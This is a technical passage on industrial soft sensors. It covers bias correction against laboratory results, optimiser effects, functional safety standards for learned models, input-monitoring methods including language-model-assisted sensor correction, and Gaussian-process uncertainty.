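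Suppose $K = 0.3$ for the column and a prompt, exact laboratory result arrives every 8 hours. If the operators hold the load at 1.167, the estimate's error of 0.36 shrinks by 30% with each result, to 0.25, 0.18 and 0.12 after 8, 16 and 24 hours. The product does not improve, because the load has not changed. If the controller stays on, it cuts the load after each correction to bring the estimate back to 1.5%, and the product improves faster than the estimate does when the load is held.

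| Hours | Load held, $K=0.3$: error of the estimate | Controller on, $K=0.3$: true impurity | Controller on, $K=1$: true impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.86% | 1.86% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.62% | 1.15% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 1.55% | 1.84% |
| 24 | 0.12 | 1.52% | 1.17% |

Full correction makes the column swing. The first result raises the estimate by 0.36, so the controller cuts the load by 0.36. Near the limit the true impurity changes by about 2 points per unit of load, twice as much as the line predicts, so the cut takes the impurity far below the limit. The next result reverses most of the correction. Each correction multiplies the error by roughly $1 - K s/\hat{s}$, where $s$ is the true slope and $\hat{s}$ the model's. This factor is 0.4 for $K = 0.3$ and −1 for full correction ($K = 1$). A soft sensor that underestimates the slope therefore needs smaller corrections, but the true slope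 is unknown.

Random laboratory error is another reason for caution, because it enters the bias and stays in the estimate until later results dilute it. Quelhas and Pinto proved in *Soft sensor models* that full correction brings the average error to zero but doubles the error variance. They simulated a refinery debutanizer whose soft sensor estimates how much heavy material is in the liquefied petroleum gas. When the feed composition varied by 5% either way, the corrected estimates were right on average but more scattered than the uncorrected ones. According to King, correction multiplies the variance by $1 + K^2$, a 12% increase for $K = 0.35$, but this formula counts only the latest correction. If errors are independent from one sample to the next, the accumulated corrections raise the variance by a fraction $K/(2-K)$, or 21%.

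King therefore prefers to separate lasting errors from random ones before correcting anything. The method keeps a running total, called a CUSUM, of the differences between laboratory results and estimates. Random differences cancel and leave the total roughly level, but a lasting error makes it climb steadily, at a slope equal to the size of the error. In one example, King calculates the correction from the last six results, by which time the usual rule with $K = 0.35$ would have made only 92% of it. Maloney, in *Automatic inferential bias adjustment*, studied five industrial digestion units that already corrected the estimate only when the running total passed a fixed trigger. In simulations, a trigger that scaled with the process's variability reduced the average error in all five.

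All of these methods fail if the plant compares the laboratory result with an estimate from the wrong time. King points out that laboratory systems often record the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one. Suppose a technician took the column's sample early, at a load of 0.8, and the laboratory correctly measured 1.14% impurity. By the scheduled time the load had reached 1.167 and the estimate was 1.50%. The system computes a gap of −0.36, but the true gap at the current load is +0.36. With $K = 0.3$ it lowers the estimate by 0.11, the controller raises the load to 1.275, and the true impurity rises from 1.86% to 2.13%.

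An on-line analyser creates a similar problem because it responds more slowly than the soft sensor, so the two differ during a disturbance even if both are right. King's remedy is to delay a copy of the estimate by the analyser's known lag and compare that copy with the reading. The correction can also disturb the loop, since the controller responds to a sudden shift in the estimate as if quality had suddenly changed. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, a page of its soft sensor manual, calls closed-loop use very common and for this reason recommends smoothing each new bias.

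### Why optimisers seek out errors

Many plants put an optimiser above the basic controllers. It may be a program that chooses the most profitable settings, or model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly forecasts the process and picks the best next moves within limits. The soft sensor in Quelhas and Pinto's refinery example feeds an MPC system.

An optimiser compares many options and picks the one with the best estimate, which is often the one with the most flattering error. Suppose ten settings of a column would all give a true impurity of 1.40%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is not:

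$$E\big[\min(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_{10})\big] \approx -1.54 \times 0.1 = -0.15.$$

The chosen setting appears to give 1.25%, which would leave 0.25 points of room below the limit, but the actual room is 0.10 points. With a hundred settings to choose from, the average underestimate rises to 0.25 points. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Validation does not reveal it, because the validation RMSE averages over all cases and the optimiser uses only the selected one.

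The effect is smaller when the options differ, because a lucky error must then outweigh the true difference. It also shrinks when errors are correlated, as they usually are for neighbouring settings of one model. Ten nearly identical settings have nearly the same error, so choosing the best-looking one does little to favour lucky errors.

Correlated errors also do harm in another way. The straight line overestimates the column's impurity at loads between about 0.21 and 0.79 and underestimates it at all higher loads. An optimiser set to increase throughput moves to the high loads, where the line is too optimistic. It then moves beyond the recorded range, because the estimate does not penalise unfamiliar loads.

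Experiments on this point usually involve simulated plants. Rossi, Mockus and colleagues (2019), in *Present and Future of Model Uncertainty Quantification in Process Systems Engineering*, compared optimisers on a simulated batch reactor. One treated the model's parameters as exactly known, while the others allowed for a range of possible values. All of them broke the reactor's operating limits at times, but the one that ignored uncertainty did so much more severely. The reactor model was physics-based with uncertain parameters, so the result supports the general mechanism but does not measure its size for a learned soft sensor.

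### What an error can cost

In the ammonia plant that Ma and colleagues study, a wrong estimate can waste hydrogen, the plant's main raw material, as well as lead to off-specification product. The shift reactors turn carbon monoxide and steam into carbon dioxide and hydrogen, but some carbon monoxide always remains. Because carbon monoxide poisons the synthesis catalyst, another unit converts the remainder into methane, using three molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon monoxide. The plant also loses the molecule of hydrogen that the shift reaction would have produced, so it loses four in total for each molecule of carbon monoxide left unconverted. If a soft sensor gave a falsely low carbon monoxide reading between laboratory results, the operators would have no reason to adjust the reactors.

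Ma and colleagues call confident errors particularly dangerous where safety or optimisation depends on the estimate, but they do not name a plant where one ruined a catalyst. Quelhas and Pinto, and Rossi and colleagues, also describe what a wrong estimate could do but do not document a loss. Few cases of harm from soft sensors are public, but this is only weak evidence that harm is rare, because a company that traced a spoiled batch to its own model would have little reason to publish it. The concern rests on calculations of how control loops respond to wrong estimates and on measured drift, like that at the Slovnaft refinery. How often such errors cause losses is unknown.

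### Layers of protection

Plants that handle dangerous materials have several layers of protection, so preventing an accident does not depend on one estimate or one controller. The basic control system keeps the process near its targets. Alarms alert an operator when a variable passes a limit. If the operator does not fix the problem, a separate safety instrumented system, with its own logic and often its own sensors and valves, shuts the equipment down. Relief valves and flares handle any excess pressure that remains.

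Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying. If something starts a dangerous sequence $f_0$ times a year and each later layer fails with probability $p_i$ when needed, the accident happens

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots$$

times a year. Suppose that impurity above 3% could start a runaway reaction in the unit after the column, and that a soft sensor error takes it there once in ten years. If operators miss one alarm in ten and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred, the accident rate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01$, or once in 10,000 years.

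The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm uses the soft sensor's estimate, it does not sound when an error in that estimate creates the hazard, because the loop is holding the estimate at 1.5%. The alarm's failure probability is then 1, and the accident rate rises to once in 1,000 years. If the shutdown system also uses the estimate, the rate rises to once in ten years.

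The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows what happens when several layers fail together, though it is only an analogy for soft sensors because the misleading number came from a physical level instrument. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators restarting a 170-foot distillation tower pumped liquid in for over three hours without letting any out. The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. it read 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid was actually at 158 feet. About 15 minutes later, liquid that had overflowed from the tower formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

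The control board operator had reasons to believe the reading. Levels normally fell as the tower heated up. A second, independent alarm that should have sounded at about 8 feet had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation. The first alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past that point, so they did not treat it as a warning. The glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the problem, but they were on separate screens and the system did not compare them.

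A soft sensor outside its operating envelope can mislead in the same way, by giving a plausible number whose trend fits the operator's expectations. The analogy is limited, because the Chemical Safety Board also blamed cost-cutting, poor training and fatigue, and some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. But one of the Board's technical points applies to any kind of sensor. The tower had no automatic shutdown for high level, so its protection depended on people acting correctly and in time, and the Board ranks such procedural safeguards as the least reliable kind. For towers where overfilling could have severe consequences, it supports redundant instruments and a safety system independent of the normal controls.

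### What the safety standards imply for learned models

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains as a measure of the probability of failure on demand. For a function that a plant seldom needs, that probability must be below one in ten for SIL 1, one in a hundred for SIL 2, one in a thousand for SIL 3 and one in ten thousand for SIL 4. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction credited to a protective function in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, and this limit would apply to a soft sensor there.

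Counting failures works for hardware, which breaks at random. Software does not wear out, so developers use stricter design and review methods as the required safety level rises. These methods assume that people wrote the software's rules and can inspect them. Khlaaf sees major limitations in applying them to AI. Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software at all. A blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels.

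Testing is a poor substitute. Showing with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred takes about 300 consecutive representative demands without a failure. For a soft sensor, representative demands are the extreme conditions that plants rarely record. Ladkin also notes that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial.

The most detailed guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its introduction warns that learning from observation can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. The report classifies uses of AI by how close the AI is to a safety function and how well existing methods can check the technology.

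At usage levels A and B, the AI works inside a safety system or helps to develop one. At level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is segregated from it and has no effect. Class I technology can satisfy existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods. Deep learning usually falls into class II or III. A linear soft sensor with three coefficients that an engineer can check by hand is probably class I.

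The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A soft sensor in a closed loop fits that description, because its errors can push the process towards a shutdown. If the model is also class III, the report offers no adequate way to assure it. If the same network's estimates were instead shown to operators on a segregated screen, it would be level D, where ordinary risk reduction is enough. Below level D, the scheme also requires all learning to happen during development, which seems to exclude soft sensors that retrain themselves in the loop.

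Ladkin objects that TR 5469's description of AI as a model that answers queries with predictions fits feedback control badly, because a controller's output is a command to a valve. This objection is stronger for learned controllers than for soft sensors, whose output is a prediction. TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements, but Ladkin expects courts to take it as a view of good practice. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in development. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

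Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system around this guidance. When hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling, their models estimate the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecast how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the flammable limit, where a conventional emergency shutdown triggers regardless of the AI's output. In laboratory releases in an open-ended channel, the average error in forecast concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01.

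Flehmig and colleagues classify their system as level D, but that is debatable. The system is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and a change in the demand on a safety system is the report's own example of level C. The shutdown logic is independent of the AI, but both use the same hydrogen readings, so one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading.

### When a point prediction is enough

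There is a good case for reporting a soft sensor's estimate without a measure of uncertainty when the estimate only advises an operator and the safety systems do not use it. The operator can compare it with other readings and order an extra laboratory sample, and a shutdown system guards against the worst outcome whatever the estimate is. Calibrating uncertainty after training also uses laboratory data that are already scarce, as Ma and colleagues point out. A wrong interval may be worse than none, as when the ±0.14 margin excluded the column's true impurity at loads just beyond those recorded.

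The argument holds only if the estimate is used as advice. If operators adjust the load whenever the estimate moves, they are part of the control loop, and the column ends up at 1.86% almost as surely as with a controller. At Texas City the operator was free to question the level reading but had no reason to, because it matched what usually happened.

Safety systems also protect people and equipment, not product quality, so no shutdown would trigger at 1.86% impurity and the laboratory would be the only check. Whether a point prediction is adequate therefore depends on how much harm an undetected error can do before the next laboratory result. For the column, the plant would have to blend or rework at most the product made in eight hours plus the time the laboratory needs. Many plants could accept that in advisory use. Rossi and colleagues doubt that point estimates suit closed-loop control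 where the product is valuable or regulated, since a single bad batch is expensive. The ammonia plant may need more than a point prediction even on an advisory screen, because excess carbon monoxide keeps reaching the next units until the late result arrives.

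## Can a plant spot inputs the model cannot handle?

A plant can catch some bad estimates without laboratory results. The process variables arrive every minute, so software can compare them with the training records and flag any that look unfamiliar or faulty. These checks work alongside any soft sensor, including one that gives only point predictions.

### Limits on single readings

The simplest check gives each input a minimum and a maximum. In the invented column, the limits on load would be 0 and 1, so the check would flag the load of 1.15 that produced the false 1.48%. A rate limit caps how far a reading may move between samples. It catches a flow transmitter that fails and drops from 0.95 to zero within a minute, which the range check misses because the recorded loads include zero. Software can also look for a reading that stays exactly constant, since a working transmitter nearly always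 shows a little noise.

Range checks already have legal force in emissions monitoring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates predictive emission monitoring systems, which are soft sensors that estimate pollutants in a chimney, such as nitrogen oxides, from process variables. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) requires an operator who wants to use such a system to show compliance with an emission limit to state the minimum and maximum of every input. The operator must support these ranges, which together form the operating envelope, with development data, vendor information or engineering calculations. If the operator does not define the envelope clearly, it covers only the range that occurred during the certification test.

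Estimates from outside the envelope do not count as quality assured, and the operator cannot use them to demonstrate compliance. The system must include a plan to detect readings outside the envelope and notify the operator. EPA's definition of a defective sensor includes a working instrument that reads outside its envelope, because nobody has validated the estimate there.

The operator also needs a sensor evaluation system that checks every input at least once a day. This can be a model that cross-checks the inputs against one another, a comparison of redundant sensors, or a spot check against a reference value. To certify a system for continual compliance, the operator compares its estimates with a reference measurement in at least 27 runs, nine each at low, middle and high load. Above 100 parts per million, the average error plus a statistical margin must not exceed 10% of the reference.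 Audits follow every quarter. An operator who certified the system at 80–100% load must test it again before relying on it at 50–100%.

This scheme has gaps. A daily check can leave a faulty input in use for most of a day. The rules govern only what an operator may report, so a controller using the same estimate could keep acting on it. The envelope is a set of separate ranges, so it does not catch an unusual combination of readings that are each within range.

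### Readings that do not belong together

ISO (2020) warns in its control chart standard, 7870-7, that separate limits for each reading mislead when the readings normally move together. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* draws the normal values of two such readings as a narrow ellipse.

Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far a point lies from the centre of such an ellipse, allowing for its shape. For two readings $z_1$ and $z_2$, standardised so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation $r$,

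$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2r\,z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-r^2}.$$

Suppose $r = 0.95$. If both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above their averages, then $T^2 = 0.225/0.0975 = 2.3$. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, then $T^2 = 8.775/0.0975 = 90$. When the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of normal values of $T^2$ fall below about 6, so the second pair is far outside the normal range, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

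This formula breaks down when readings are almost copies of one another. In the column's records, temperature follows load exactly, so $r = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids the problem. It replaces the readings with uncorrelated combinations, called components, and keeps only those that vary most. For two readings with correlation 0.95 the components are

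$$t_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},$$

with variances of 1.95 and 0.05. An engineer would keep $t_1$, the shared movement, and treat $t_2$ as noise. $T^2$ then adds up the squares of the components that the engineer kept, each divided by its variance. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) is the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the ones that those components reproduce.

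| Standardised readings | $T^2$, both components | $T^2$, first component only | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 and +1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| +1.5 and −1.5 | 90 | 0 | 4.5 |
| +4 and +4 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 95% limit | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0.19 |

Once the engineer drops the second component, $T^2$ no longer reacts to the contradictory pair, but SPE does. An extreme but consistent pair, such as +4 and +4, shows up only in $T^2$. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) therefore recommends using both. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes $T^2$ as a monitor of variation within known bounds and SPE as a sign of events that break the known correlations. For the column's heater failure, with load at 0.9 and temperature at 0.3, SPE would be 2.2, compared with zero throughout the records.

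The usual limits assume bell-shaped data, which can make $T^2$ worse than a plain range check. The column's loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a range check would flag any load above 1. With a 99% limit of 6.6, $T^2$ flags nothing until the load passes 1.24. The control loop that settled at a load of 1.167, with 1.86% impurity in the product, has a $T^2$ of 5.3 and would run indefinitely without an alarm. A 95% limit would catch it, but on bell-shaped data that limit flags one normal sample in twenty, or 72 a day at one sample a minute, and operators soon ignore an alarm that goes off so often.

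PCA monitoring remains a common first stage. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses it on a simulated reactor and distillation column, and language models then diagnose the fault and choose a response. Flagging a fault doesn't guarantee a remedy, since in four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action evaluated could save the run.

### Distance from the recorded cases

$T^2$ measures distance from one centre, which makes little sense for a plant with several normal states. Suppose the column makes two grades, one at loads from 0 to 0.3 and the other from 0.7 to 1. The average load is 0.5, so a load of 0.5 gets a perfect $T^2$ of zero, although the column has never run at that load.

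A nearest-neighbour check instead compares the current inputs with the most similar recorded cases. He and Wang, in *Principal Component based k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule for Semiconductor Process Fault Detection*, add up the squared distances to the three closest cases and set the alarm threshold so that nearly all normal samples fall below it. In the 90 samples from the two-grade column, neighbouring recorded loads are about 0.007 apart, but a load of 0.5 is 0.2 from the closest recorded case, so the check would clearly flag it.

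He and Wang tested this on data from a machine that etches aluminium on silicon wafers, with 107 normal wafers and 20 on which engineers had deliberately caused faults. The data came from three experiments run weeks apart, and the machine had shifted between them. $T^2$ and SPE together flagged 13 of the 20 faults. The nearest-neighbour methods found four more, and no method found the other three. He and Wang add that PCA does about as well once the engineer removes the differences between the experiments, so part of the advantage of the nearest-neighbour check is that it needs less preparation. However, it has to keep the whole training set in memory, which mattered to a company like Intel with over 30,000 such models.

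Distance can also indicate how large the error is likely to be. Kaneko, Arakawa and Funatsu (2009), in *Relationships between applicability domain and accuracy of prediction of regression models*, related a soft sensor's errors to the distance from the nearest training sample, and detected faults better than a traditional method. When a soft sensor and a hardware analyser disagree, the analyser is more likely to be at fault if the inputs are close to the training data, and the model if they are far away. Kaneko and Funatsu (2013), in *Applicability domain of soft sensor models based on one‐class support vector machine*, replaced distance with an estimate of how densely the training data fill the region around the current inputs, which separated analyser faults from model errors better on real plant data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a density measure also separates trustworthy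 predictions of material properties from untrustworthy ones, though such tests are harder to pass when the whole plant changes.

A plain distance treats all inputs as equally important. If the column's records include cooling-water temperature, an unusually hot summer puts every sample far from the training data, even if that temperature has no influence on impurity. Operators then get weeks of flags on good estimates.

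### Rebuilding one sensor from the others

Once the inputs are flagged, the plant has to work out which one is wrong. Two readings are not enough to do this. If load is at +1.5 and temperature at −1.5, load may be right and temperature should be about +1.4, or temperature may be right and load should be about −1.4. A third reading can resolve this. Suppose three readings normally agree and now show +1.5, +1.5 and −1.5. Their SPE is 6. Replacing the last one with +1.5 brings the SPE to zero, while replacing either of the others with the average of the remaining two only lowers it to 4.5. The last sensor is therefore probably the faulty one, and +1.5 is the best substitute for its reading.

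Qin, Yue and Dunia (1997), in *Self-Validating Inferential Sensors with Application to Air Emission Monitoring*, built this idea into a soft sensor. They point out that every extra input raises the chance that at least one has failed. With ten inputs that are each faulty 1% of the time, at least one is faulty about 10% of the time. Their method uses a PCA model to identify the failed sensor and estimate its reading from the others, and the soft sensor then uses that estimate.

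Ciarlo, Bonica and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment and Testing of Sensor Validation Algorithms for Environmental Monitoring Applications*, tried the same approach on emission models for a catalytic cracking unit at a European refinery. Their software estimates each input from the rest, and if the reading differs from the estimate by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and substitutes the estimate. When they replaced every input with its estimate as a severe test, the error in the nitrogen oxide estimate rose only from 2.4% to 2.85%. The sensors behind the substituted values were apparently working, so the test shows that healthy sensors share enough information to replace one another, but not how well the method identifies a faulty one.

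Replacing an unusual reading with an estimate is dangerous when the reading is correct. The column's temperature fell to 0.3 when the heater failed. A reconstruction from load would put it back at 0.9, which would hide the upset. EPA calls such substitutes reconciled data and allows them only with prior approval.

### Choosing reference sensors with a language model

Reconstructing a suspect sensor's reading requires reference signals that fail independently of that sensor, and correlation cannot identify them. For example, an input that the control system calculates from the load meter correlates perfectly with load but shares every error of that meter. Plant documents usually record which values the system calculates and which it measures. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, July 2026) proposes a method, MCC, that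 uses a language model to extract this information.

The language model works only before deployment. It reads variable names, units and process descriptions and writes a short account of how the plant obtains each variable and what the variable depends on. A second model converts each account into a fixed list of 128 numbers. A small numerical model uses these lists to choose a few reference readings for each variable, and learns from normal data how to combine those readings into an independent estimate $x^*$ of the reading $x$.

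In operation, MCC measures the gap between $x$ and $x^*$ in units of $s$, the typical gap in clean data. It weights this conflict by the quality of the references and subtracts the median conflict of the other variables, so that a real change in the plant, which moves many readings at once, does not trigger a correction. If the result exceeds 95% of the values in clean data, MCC moves the reading towards the estimate:

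$$x_{\text{corrected}} = x + \frac{a}{1+s}\,(x^* - x),$$

where $a$ rises from 0 at the 95% mark to 1 for the most extreme conflicts. If a temperature reads −1.5, its references imply +1.4 and $s$ is 0.25, even the strongest correction moves the reading only 80% of the way, to +0.82.

Zong, Jia and He tested eight types of neural network on three tasks: forecasting the temperature of steel ladles during preheating, and estimating solids concentration in a thickener and penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. MCC reduced the average error in all 24 combinations of network and task. The mean reduction was 80.3% on inputs that the researchers had corrupted with offsets, drifts, spikes and similar faults. It was 30.7% on inputs without added corruption, which they call real tests, although the fermentation data are simulated there too.

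The reduction averaged 30.7% but varied widely between tasks, at about 39% for the ladles, 44% for the fermentation and only 9% for the thickener. For the thickener, the networks explained about 20% of the variation with or without MCC. Most of its test runs involve process changes, such as different slurry properties, which correcting the sensors does little to address.

The language model does contribute. On corrupted fermentation data, one network's average error was 3.28 without correction, 1.82 when the researchers chose references by correlation, and 0.93 with the full method, so correlation alone achieved more than half of the improvement. The method also depends on plant documents that match the instruments in the field. The researchers trained each network on corrected inputs, so a plant would probably have to retrain and revalidate its existing soft sensor.

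### Correcting the estimate within bounds

ROAM (Reasoning-Driven Open Adaptation for Specialist Models), also published in July 2026, adjusts the soft sensor's output without changing the sensor itself. It comes from the study by Zong and colleagues that compared seven types of model on the thickener. At the start of each operating interval, a language model reads maintenance records, operating logs and diagnostics from the first readings. It then estimates how likely each of five problems is: a constant offset in the measurements, a wrong scale, a hidden change in load, a change in how fast the process responds, and a change in the relation between inputs and output. ROAM starts from these estimates, with stated uncertainties, and updates them as laboratory results and further readings arrive.

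The corrected estimate is, in simplified form,

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_0 + \gamma\,\alpha\,c,$$

where $\hat{y}_0$ is the original estimate and $c$ the correction that the current beliefs imply. The factor $\alpha$ is small when the beliefs are uncertain compared with their size. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks as uncertainty grows and as the situation moves away from those that ROAM met in training. If the column's soft sensor gave 1.48%, the beliefs implied a correction of +0.30 and the factors were 0.5 and 0.4, the result would be 1.54%. In very unfamiliar conditions the factors approach zero, and the plant is back to the original estimate. That avoids a wild correction, but the original estimate is least reliable in exactly those conditions.

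ROAM cut the average error by about 20% on the thickener's hidden changes, where all seven models had failed, but the models still explained less than 40% of the variation. Removing both safeguards cut one model's error by 77%, but made that model about 9% worse than no correction when the change was visible in the inputs. The gain was far larger than the loss in absolute terms, so the safeguards look too strict for this benchmark. A plant would still want some protection against a mistaken language model, and the researchers say their safeguards do not guarantee improvement in every case. For instance, one network's error on faulty thickener readings rose slightly.

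The language model contributed little. Replacing it with neutral starting beliefs reduced the cut for the same model only from 20.2% to 19.6%. Most of the gain came from laboratory results and diagnostics during the interval. Each thickener interval lasted 300 minutes, and the column's laboratory, with one sample every eight hours, would often deliver no result in that time. Zong and colleagues also report that corrections work less well when several things change at once or when usable written records are missing.

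### What the inputs cannot show

Some false readings are too plausible for any of these checks to catch. The load transmitter that drifts down by 0.01 a month, for example, is off by 0.35 standard deviations after ten months. If the temperature normally follows the load with a correlation of 0.95, this offset raises the average $T^2$ from 2 to 3.2, still well below the limit of 6. A running total of the difference between the two readings, like King's CUSUM, would find the drift sooner, but only if the temperature reading is sound.

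Faults that several instruments share are harder to spot because the readings still agree with one another. If the load meter shows 0.65 at a true load of 0.95 and the plant calculates two more inputs from it, all three are consistent and within range, but the straight line gives 0.98% impurity when the truth is 1.40%. MCC can avoid using calculated values as references if the documents identify them, but it cannot handle a fault that shifts every input, because it treats a common movement as a real change in the plant. When its developers shifted all 22 correctable fermentation inputs together, it made no correction for the one they examined.

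These checks also cannot detect a change like the ageing of the solid in the simulated methane plant, which altered neither the network's inputs nor any statistic calculated from them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general rule that, without measured outcomes, software can detect only changes that also affect the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms it on 1.37 million consumer loans. When the experimenter altered only the records of who defaulted, the monitoring measures did not change in any of the ten yearly windows. This result follows from the rule and would hold for any data. In a real plant, many changes like ageing also disturb some inputs, so the practical question is how often they leave all the inputs unchanged.

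One industrial case suggests that input monitoring can miss a long run of biased estimates. In *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, Chen, Castillo and colleagues studied a linear soft sensor with four inputs on a process with three distillation columns. They fitted it to 735 samples and tested it on the next 750, which covered about fifteen months. The estimates were clearly offset from the laboratory values for the first 320 test samples, but $T^2$ and SPE showed abnormal conditions only between samples 140 and 160.

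Chen and colleagues therefore added a check against laboratory results. After each result, a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as data arrive, re-estimates the soft sensor's coefficients. If the estimates stay far from the coefficients in use for several results in a row while $T^2$ and SPE are normal, the software refits the model. If $T^2$ or SPE is high, it waits, so that the model does not learn from an upset. Ten such updates over the test period lowered the RMSE from 0.75 to 0.64. Refitting after every sample lowered it to 0.63, but the coefficients swung widely and some changed sign, which made no physical sense. The check assumes that the laboratory results are correct. It is also slow. With a result about every six hours, waiting for five discrepancies in a row would take more than a day.

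## How do Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks express doubt?

A probabilistic soft sensor gives a range for the quality variable, whereas input checks can only flag unusual readings. Ideally, the range widens where the plant's records contain little relevant data. Methods differ in which sources of error they include and in how much they depend on settings that can't be checked against the records.

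### Networks that estimate their own noise

The simplest probabilistic network is the kind with a second output for its own error variance. Its training loss comes from treating each laboratory result as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(x)}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right).$$

The network is trained to find the weights that make the recorded results most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability, without its constant term, is the loss from the earlier discussion of extrapolated variances. This loss is lowest when the variance at each input equals the average squared error there. If the estimates at a load of 0.9 miss three laboratory results by 0.05, −0.10 and 0.05 points, the best variance is 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07 points.

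These variance networks leave out model uncertainty because training produces a single set of weights. Another set might fit the records equally well but give a very different estimate at an unfamiliar load, and neither network's variance would include that difference.

The variance can also be wrong inside the recorded range. If the network is flexible enough to pass exactly through a record, the squared error there is zero, and training can keep lowering the loss by shrinking the variance towards zero. The network then gives narrow intervals because it has memorised the noise. Using a small network to predict the variance limits this. In their penicillin soft sensor, Ma and colleagues use one with a single hidden layer of four units.

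Training can also leave the estimate poor during upsets. Each record's influence on the estimate is proportional to $(y-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so for the same error, a record with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 has 1/25 the influence of one with 0.1. Because upsets are hard to predict, training can settle on a large variance for them and do little to improve the estimate. The interval may be roughly right, but the soft sensor is least useful during upsets, which is when the plant most needs it.

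### Gaussian processes: doubt as distance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The modeler chooses how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related, given the distance between those inputs, rather than choosing a formula such as a straight line.

One laboratory result is enough to show the calculation. Let $y_1$ be the result at one input and $f$ the unknown true value at another input a distance $d$ away, both measured from the average. Before any data, the true value has variance 1 everywhere (the prior variance), and the laboratory adds noise with variance 0.01. The covariance between the two true values is

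$$k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which quality changes noticeably. The best estimate of $f$ is some multiple $a\,y_1$, with expected squared error

$$E\big[(f-a\,y_1)^2\big] = 1 - 2ak + 1.01\,a^2.$$

This is smallest at $a = k/1.01$, which gives

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k\,y_1}{1.01}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1.01}.$$

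| Distance from the record | Standard deviation, length scale 1 | Standard deviation, length scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 or less |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

With a length scale of 1, the standard deviation is 0.48 at a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 3 it reaches the prior value of 1.0, because the record provides almost no information there. If the engineer wrongly sets the length scale to 10, the standard deviation at a distance of 3 is only 0.31, and the estimate stays close to $y_1$. If the correct length scale is 1, the resulting 95% interval contains the true value about a third of the time. These standard deviations are for the true value, so an interval for the next laboratory result must also include the noise variance, which raises 0.48 to 0.49.

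With $n$ records, the same reasoning gives

$$\mu_* = m_* + \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}), \qquad s_*^2 = k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

Here $\mathbf{K}$ contains the covariances between all pairs of records, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains the covariances between the records and the new input. The prior variance at the new input is $k_{**}$, the noise variance is $\sigma_n^2$, and $m$ is the prior mean, the value of the estimate when there are no nearby data.

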